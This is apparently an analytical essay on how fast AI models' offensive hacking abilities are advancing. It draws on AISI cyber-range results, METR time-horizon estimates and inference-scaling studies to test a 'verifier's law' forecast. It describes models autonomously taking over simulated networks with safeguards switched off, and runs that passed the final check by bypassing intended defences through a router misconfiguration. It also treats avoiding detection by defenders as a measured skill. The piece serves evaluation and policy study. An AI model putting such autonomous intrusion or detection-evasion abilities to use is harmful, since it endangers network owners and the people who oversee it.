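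A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same flaws, rewarding one for each step it completes toward an exploit and the other only for full exploits. The test would then have to compare how many full exploits each copy produces on new flaws, because a model rewarded for each step could learn to complete only the easy steps.

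## 2026: attacks on whole simulated networks

On a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, the model gets only a goal, whereas in the exploit tests researchers gave it a flaw and a target. It has to decide which machine to attack, what to do with a stolen password and when to give up on a lead, and it has to link these steps together. AISI points out that a CTF task tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines and take experts days or weeks.

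A range also tests whether a model can recover from mistakes. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If any failure ends the attempt, the model will finish about 3% of its attacks. If it detects each failure and can retry that step once, again with a 90% chance of success, it will finish about 72%.

Most decisions in a long attack get no immediate feedback such as a rejected password or an error message. A model that spends three hours searching one server doesn't learn whether another would have been a better choice, and a file it ignored may have held a name it needed ten steps later. The final goal is as easy to check as any flag, but that check comes only once, at the end. Ranges are therefore a harder test of the forecast than single puzzles, because if AI needs frequent checks to learn, it should be slow to master long attacks.

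### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI placed the flaws along a set route so it can measure how far each model gets. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

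*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and a second one, and found that they got further with larger token budgets. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the early 2026 models, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI reported that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps.

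The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but models took longer to solve it, so step counts are a poor guide to a range's difficulty. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck among the office computers, so the failure shows little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain much of the difference between three successes and six. The first successes on Cooling Tower are stronger evidence that the newer version was better.

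Both networks were small and had planted weaknesses, and nobody was defending them. AISI therefore set out to build something harder.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the builders planted no route to compromise, so the models had to find one that the builders hadn't intended.

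*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, one each for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run security software.

Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login. Its goal was to take control of the research group's Windows systems by recovering the main administrator account's password hash (the scrambled form of a password that a computer stores instead of the password). AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

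| Model | Released in 2026 | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

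Some news coverage compared the five hours spent passing the test with the five months spent building it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this doesn't compare AI attackers with human ones. AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

As well as running known tools, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on knowledge of cryptography and the internal workings of Windows and network protocols. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges, although those contained deliberately planted attack routes, which gave models less reason to do original research.

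The test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- **Safeguards:** AISI switched off the protections that normally limit the models' help with hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with them.
- **Defenders:** Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
- **Starting point:** A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face outwards.
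- **Windows protections:** AISI turned off a set of features that includes Credential Guard, which shields login secrets, because they didn't work well on simulated machines.
- **Updates:** The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The router mistake matters most for interpreting the result. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks the models in effect started with a foothold already inside the network. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a well-built network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

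The recovered hash was genuine, so these runs passed the final check even though the models had bypassed some of the intended defences. This is a mild case of prediction 3, that AI passes a partial check without doing what the check was meant to verify. It is mild because real networks also have misconfigured routers, and an attacker would use one.

Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access. The network lacked the cloud services, real users and forgotten old systems that often give attackers a way in, although a larger network also takes longer to explore. Zorz adds that better tools around the model, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

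OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety rules, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, one of the two ways a model can reach this level is by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. It is debatable whether Zero Energy counts as hardened, given its missing protections. In Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did not succeed against "fully hardened targets".

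### Long attacks and the predicted order

Prediction 2 is that models will be worse at reconnaissance, which includes judging which leads are worth following, than at building exploits. To succeed on Zero Energy, a model had to find a promising lead among many poor ones. GPT-6 Astra, which also scored 100% on ExploitBench, did so in every completed run. So the same model did well on a well-checked skill and a poorly checked one, although under the forecast the second should come later.

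This is weak evidence against the prediction. Zero Energy is a small network, and the router mistake gave the models direct access to the most valuable machines. GPT-6 Astra also had a median of 42.6 hours per run, so it had time to follow many bad leads before finding a good one and may have succeeded more through persistence than judgement.

Other results fit the forecast better. Irregular gave the same models both short tasks and long scenarios, in which a model has to plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures:

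| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was good at the separate skills but usually failed when it had to combine them. AISI found a similar gap in the downloadable model GLM-5.2. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which is about three months older than Opus 4.6. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the range result as weaker evidence because there are few ranges.

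Long attacks would come later even if every step could be checked perfectly, because small error rates add up over many steps. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, but AISI can't tell from this whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The lag was also short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, but a model released two months later solved it every time.

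A defender of verifier's law could reply that a task is checkable enough if its final goal is clear. A trainer can reward the whole attack when it succeeds, and over many attempts, useful decisions will appear more often in successful attacks than in failed ones. Jason Wei makes much the same point about averaging yes-or-no results.

The reply is sound in principle, but training this way would be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and the final check gives only a single yes or no for the whole run. Xiaomi's training makes 16 attempts at each task, which would cost about $2,700 at the median cost on Zero Energy. If every attempt failed, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did, the model would learn nothing from them.

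A developer could get round this by starting with short attacks and lengthening them as the model improves, or by adding checks for partial progress. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a test on real phones, databases and other systems, shows that such checks are possible even when nobody knows the route in advance. On a phone, for example, the testers install an app with a unique name that the web browser has no legitimate way to learn. If the name appears in the reasoning of a model attacking through the browser, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the final goal.

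AISI's and Irregular's results do not show whether OpenAI trained its models in any of these ways. The Astra models may have learned to manage long tasks from other work, such as programming, where tests give more frequent feedback. If so, their results on the ranges would be evidence that skills carry over from well-checked work to poorly checked work, and the checks on hacking itself would explain less of the progress.

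The reply also weakens the forecast. If a flag at the end makes every earlier decision checkable, then reconnaissance is as checkable as building exploits, and prediction 2 no longer implies that AI will master one before the other. The forecast then predicts only that AI should improve much more at skills that affect the result of the final check than at skills that don't.

Avoiding detection is the best test of this version of the forecast, because a model on a range without defenders can reach the goal even if its activity is easy to detect. Irregular's results fit the forecast. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success on long scenarios more than doubled, while success at avoiding detection barely changed. Avoiding detection had plenty of room to improve, unlike the other two kinds of short task, which were near their maximum scores.

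This evidence is still thin, because it comes from two models by one company and only 22 short tasks. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the tasks, and both must have been about avoiding detection, since it scored 100% on the other types of task. Those two may just be very hard, or impossible.

### Attacks that nobody is watching

In April, AISI wrote that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. Zero Energy has security software but no one to act on the alerts, so results from it can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access once defenders started looking, or do real damage on a live network.

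Defenders could change the results a great deal, because they would have hours to react. Even the fastest run on Zero Energy lasted more than five hours, and half of GPT-6 Astra's took longer than 42 hours. The experiments that impressed AISI could also reveal an attacker on a live network. But the test didn't penalize conspicuous activity, so the models had no reason to avoid it. They might act more carefully if told that someone was watching.

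Irregular suggests that a future version of FrontierCyber could measure this by requiring a model to reach its goal without setting off specified alarms. Like the Russian operation's tests against security products, this check would miss any form of detection that wasn't specified, such as a person noticing that an administrator had logged in at an odd hour.

The ranges also leave out tricking people, the other stage that the forecast expects AI to master last. Zero Energy has no real users to deceive, so every successful run had to rely on attacking the machines. Many real attackers start by deceiving an employee, and a model that can take over a whole network from inside may still be poor at writing the message that would get it in.

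## How fast capability grew, compared with other kinds of work

According to prediction 1, AI should improve faster at well-checked hacking tasks than at poorly checked work of similar difficulty. Testing this requires a measure of difficulty that applies to both. The most widely used measure is the time a human expert needs for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed a method that uses this measure to give each model a single score, the time horizon (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

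### How to estimate a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at any task length. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

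The curve has this form, where m is the human time for a task and H is the model's 50% horizon:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(H/m)))

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts its average at about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed at about 35% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 24-minute tasks. At this slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so comparing one model's 80% horizon with another's 50% horizon would be badly misleading.

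A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

If a horizon starts at H0 and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

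H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks. With a doubling time of 8 months, the horizon a year later would be 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would be about 94 minutes. The horizon would reach an eight-hour working day after 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one.

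### Estimates for hacking

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, based on the best models since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above this trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

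Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder reported the results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It was roughly three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026.

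An earlier study by Peters, from June 2025, found a similar doubling time of about 5 months but a horizon of only 6 minutes. Going from 6 minutes to three hours in eight months would take almost five doublings, far more than the growth rate in either study would produce. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap, since Peters gave each model one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times. Horizons from different studies therefore shouldn't be plotted on one curve, even when the growth rates are similar.

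### Token caps and long tasks

AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without a cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. But a cap also slows the measured trend. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in summer 2026, found that the compute a model needed rose roughly in line with the time the task takes a human, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers the measured horizons of newer models the most, because they can attempt those tasks.

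Raising the cap to 50 million tokens lifted the best 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper. If the doubling time under the low cap were still 4.7 months, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months on the steeper trend. AISI had listed no newer doubling time on its blog by late November. When Lyptus raised its own cap from 2 million tokens to 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon similarly rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

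By May, AISI's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, even under the low cap. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. With so few failures, there is little evidence of the task length at which success would start to fall, so the 14-hour figure from the fitted curve is probably an extrapolation.

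METR has the same difficulty with software. It considers any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but it had times from people who completed the task for only five of the 31. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in 2025, when the best models' horizons were in that range.

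Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. If every task takes people half as long as estimated, every horizon halves, but the time between doublings stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the trend. This could happen if METR's longest tasks went to its strongest professionals, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

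### Software and mathematics

Software is the closest comparison for hacking, because a program can test code about as easily as it can check a flag. Using METR's data, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon for software doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Its estimate for hacking, over nearly the same period, was 4.7 months.

That difference is too small to rank the two fields. METR's January revision, which mainly changed the tasks, shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The fields also overlap, since METR's software set contains some cybersecurity tasks.

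| Work | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | AISI |
| Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | AISI, from METR's data |
| Hacking | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | Lyptus, in The Decoder |
| Software | Since 2019 | 50% | 6.4 months | METR |
| Hacking | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | Lyptus, in The Decoder |
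| Software | Since 2024 | 50% | 2.9 months | METR |
| Contest mathematics | To mid-2025 | 50% | About 3 months | METR |
| Self-driving | To mid-2025 | Other method | About 20 months | METR |

AI's software ability grew faster than its hacking ability in all three pairs. The gap is much wider in the comparisons with Lyptus, but Lyptus capped its models at two million tokens, while METR tries to give models enough computing power for their scores to level off. With a higher cap, hacking might have matched software or even slightly passed it. The evidence suggests that hacking kept pace with software, but not that it pulled ahead.

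Verifier's law would predict similar progress in two fields with similarly good checks. The simpler idea that hacking is largely programming, and improves along with it, would predict the same.

Contest mathematics also has a very good check, because each problem has a known answer. METR's doubling time for it, about three months, is rougher than the software figures because METR had no recorded human times for the contest problems. It estimated them from the length of the exam, assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

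The same comparison covered AI agents that operate a computer through its screen or web pages. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, although they were growing at a similar rate. On one of these tests, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures. So a field can lag by about two years for a reason that has little to do with how easy its results are to check.

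### Work that is harder to check

Self-driving improved the slowest of the fields METR examined, at about 0.6 doublings a year. This fits prediction 1, since serious driving errors are rare and nobody can rerun a crash on a real road. But it is weak support, because the data come from one company's cars and self-driving was the only field in the comparison that METR measured in the real world. Hacking might also appear to improve slowly if researchers could measure it only on live, defended networks.

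AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covered hacking and other fields but used a different measure for each. In hacking, models went from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some expert-level tasks in 2025. On hour-long software tasks, their success rate rose from under 5% to over 40%. In biology, they far surpassed people with PhDs on written questions, which are easy to mark. AISI also saw considerable progress in writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments, where checking the advice can require running the experiment. That progress is weak evidence against the forecast, but the measures differ too much to tell whether it was faster or slower than progress in hacking.

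In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new tests of AI, which METR staff then judged. None of the tests was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

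These results are much worse than the same generation of models achieved on hacking tests, as expected from the forecast. But models improved here too. METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". That change can't be converted into a doubling time. Designing a good test may also be harder than most of the hacking tasks, and prediction 1 is about work of similar difficulty.

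Data from inside AI companies come closer to a common unit. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with the horizons METR's trend implies for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the implied horizons from June to October 2026.

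Poor checks could explain part of this gap. But real work also depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of a company's own code, which METR deliberately keeps out of its tasks. And Naam compared the companies' data with extrapolated horizons, which may be too long.

METR has some evidence that isn't affected by the difference in subject matter. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests. This supports prediction 3, because the automatic tests had accepted work with other faults. It doesn't show that the unchecked qualities were improving more slowly, as prediction 1 requires.

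Raising the token cap could also widen hacking's lead over work that is hard to check, without any difference in what the models had learned. In AISI's summer study, extra computing kept improving hacking scores, but on HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI attributes the difference to how well an agent can check its own work.

### Work without a horizon

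Few scores exist for poorly checked work, and METR's horizons add little because METR picks tasks that a program can score. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, are largely missing from the benchmarks it compared.

A horizon is also meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for the models. Questions about videos are easy to score, but METR found almost no such relationship for them, so it left them out of its main analysis. The answer to such a question may depend on a few moments of an hour-long recording.

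The choice of benchmarks can also exaggerate growth. METR thinks researchers may build tests in fields where progress is about to happen, and that developers can readily train models on tasks that are easy to score. If this bias affects hacking, software and mathematics alike, it distorts comparisons among them less than comparisons with work that has no benchmark.

A better test of prediction 1 would be to time people on work that is hard to check, such as planning a research project, and have experts grade several generations of models on the same work without knowing who did it. Each long task would need several graders, who would have to keep the same standard from year to year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

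## More attempts or better models

A hacking score can rise because a new model has learned more or because testers allow more attempts. Only gains from learning can support verifier's law, so a test of the law has to separate the two.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

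1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. When p is 8%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%, and reaching 95% takes 36 attempts. When p is 1%, the chance in ten attempts is less than 10%, and reaching 95% takes 299.

The formula applies to a single task and overestimates the score on a whole set. Suppose a model averages 8% because it solves half of the tasks 16% of the time and never solves the others. Ten attempts at each task would raise its score to 41%, and no number of attempts would raise it above 50%. Wei and colleagues gave an open model up to ten attempts at each task in three sets of CTF tasks and found that each extra attempt added less than the one before.

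More attempts also help only if they differ, because a model that misreads a program the same way every time gains nothing from a tenth try. At Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*) told each copy of the model searching for flaws to concentrate on a different file, so that the copies wouldn't keep finding the same bug.

### Why the attempts need an oracle

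Sean Heelan's test of o3 on Linux kernel code shows what happens when nothing checks the answers. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025), he first asked the model to find a flaw that he already knew about, in about 3,300 lines of code. Over 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. (His figures add up to 102.)

At those rates, ten runs have a 57% chance of producing at least one hit and a 96% chance of producing at least one false alarm. More runs raise both chances but leave the ratio at 3.5 false alarms per hit. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the known flaw once in 100 runs, and he put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. He came across the new kernel flaw by reading those reports himself.

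In a reply to a reader, Heelan wrote that a model can produce 99% nonsense as long as something filters it out. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer as such a filter. They ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the $20,000 total is a better guide to the cost of such a search because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

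More attempts can't fix a check that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose 8% of attempts are right and another 2% are wrong but pass. The first attempt to pass will be right 80% of the time, however many attempts the user allows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit on programming tasks with incomplete tests. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed, so no number of retries could match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong model's first try. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

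Generate-and-check therefore works much better for finding memory errors than for repairing them. For example, retrying patches for the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws would not have lowered the share of wrong patches among those that passed the checks.

### Heelan's exploit experiment

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) reported an experiment with a much better check. Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to exploit a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of his agents had found the flaw, so there was no published exploit to copy. He set six scenarios with different goals and defences.

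The agents produced over 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. Most of the challenges took less than an hour. In the hardest, GPT-5.2 had to write a file with several modern defences on and QuickJS's own file-handling functions removed. It succeeded after 50 million tokens and just over three hours. This cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running in parallel.

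The exploits were simple to check. In one scenario, an exploit counted as working if a test program received a network connection that QuickJS can't normally make.

From this, Heelan argues that the number of tokens an attacker can afford will soon matter more than the number of hackers they employ. He thinks a task can scale with spending in this way under two conditions:

- **Search:** an agent can explore possible solutions without human help, and the model is good enough for its next step to depend sensibly on the last result.
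- **Self-checking:** the agent has a fast, accurate and automatic way to tell whether a solution works.

Fuzzers meet the second condition but not the first. Heelan thinks Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had reached the necessary level for QuickJS, where he ran out of budget before the models reached the limit of their ability. He was less sure about the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, which have at least ten times as much code. His caution was reasonable, since extra time barely helped Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym a few months later.

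He has stronger doubts about work on a live target, such as getting in, moving through a network, staying there and taking data. The agent has to search while defenders watch, and one bad move can end the operation. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, also distinguishes developing exploits offline from intruding into a live system. Wei and colleagues set k to 1 in the formula when the attacker can't reset the target, so an 8% chance of success stays at 8%.

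Heelan suggests watching site reliability engineering, a lawful job with the same difficulty. These engineers keep companies' live systems running, and an agent doing their work could delete a database that customers depend on. In January he knew of no company that had fully automated the job. If general-purpose models start doing it well, he would expect them to manage live intrusions too. AISI's ranges are undefended, so they can't show whether models can do that.

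### What a larger token budget buys

Longer attempts and extra attempts both use tokens, but a longer attempt lets an agent test an idea, read the error and change its approach. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* contrasts this with 2025, when people typically asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file and submitted whatever it wrote.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost around $10 on average and never more than $60.

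Steady gains per doubling soon require very large token budgets. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the pattern held, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens. Irregular therefore suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. Cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

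Long attacks take many tokens to finish. According to AISI, no model completed its range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. In April, Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached the limit of 100 million, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. Willison (2026) repeats Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders will have to spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers spend using them. That goes beyond the evidence, because steps completed on a range with planted weaknesses are a poor measure of how many flaws remain in a well-tested program.

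*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, on five tests outside hacking. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models have to change real software, the average rose only from 67% to 70%. Newer models generally gained less from the split. Hacking a network is more like the software test, because ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would all have stopped well short of finishing The Last Ones.

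The same study measured how much an oracle helps during an attempt. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs an oracle told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. On the other three tests, the feedback made no statistically significant difference to success.

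Even the runs without feedback relied on an oracle for their scores, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. They did no hacking runs without feedback, so the study can't show how much hacking scores depend on the oracle's feedback.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Running the same model in different scaffolds shows how much of its score comes from the surrounding software. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one mid-level model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks.

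| Setup | Tasks solved, of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest scaffold (CAI) | 7 | $727 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Four scaffolds in parallel, not communicating | 17 | $7,322 |
| Four scaffolds in parallel, sharing findings | 19 | $5,480 |

Changing the scaffold doubled the score, with no change to the model or the flag. Spending explains part of the difference, since the weakest scaffold was limited to $10 and 100 turns per run, but Codex matched Claude Code at a third of the cost. Sharing findings led to two more solved tasks, which could be luck. Even the best setup left 14 tasks unsolved, while Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it that April, so a better scaffold did not achieve as much as a much better model.

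Scaffolds can also contain human expertise. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, put a very small model into a system with hand-written search patterns, a collection of exploits and AddressSanitizer. The system found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the model produced no confirmed crashes, although it named the right line of code for two of the flaws. The full system's score therefore reflects its designers' knowledge as well as the model's ability.

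A much larger search can find real vulnerabilities with a fixed model. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, which automatically searches for better scaffolds. Using an open model, it found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, and the vendor confirmed all of them. The search used 192 AI chips for a week, or about 32,000 chip-hours, compared with the 8 chip-hours that Wei and colleagues allowed.

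### Newer models on the same budget

Extra attempts can't explain progress when the token budget stays the same. AISI capped every model at 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple scaffold, yet the 80% time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, a rate of about sixfold a year.

AISI's later figures allow a rough comparison between the effect of tokens and the effect of better models:

| 80% time horizon | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
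|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The frontier in summer 2026 | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

Using twenty times as many tokens multiplied the horizon by six or seven, depending on the model. Using the better model multiplied it by three on the small token budget and by 3.5 on the large one. Tokens made more difference in this comparison, but the sixfold gain they gave the weaker model is only about as large as the gain from a year of new models on the small budget. The 14-hour figure is also probably an extrapolation. Because the two effects multiply, there is no single correct way to divide the total gain between them.

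Anthropic's internal tests also show large gains with the number of attempts fixed. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers and took full control of ten programs, while the other two models took full control of none.

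The formula implies that Opus 4.6 would need about 160 independent attempts to have the same chance of success as one attempt by Mythos Preview, given their success rates of 0.8% and 72.4% in Anthropic's Firefox test. That estimate may be too low, because Opus 4.6's few successes may all have come from the easiest flaws.

Extra attempts therefore explain less of the progress in building exploits than in finding flaws. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of a hundred is useful if a sanitizer can check all hundred. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for the same money. But extra attempts don't explain all the progress in finding flaws. In Heelan's kernel test, which gave each model 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw in 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

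Outside hacking, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at the time of use to perform as well. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, also found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every budget. An attacker can make up for a weaker model by spending more on attempts, but only up to a point.

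Under a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens, an agent can still search by writing and testing many versions of an exploit, and one that wastes fewer tokens can test more. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the hard tasks, succeeded more consistently, and used fewer output tokens on the CTF tasks they could solve. Part of the improvement AISI measured may therefore come from better search.

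### Successful attempts as training data

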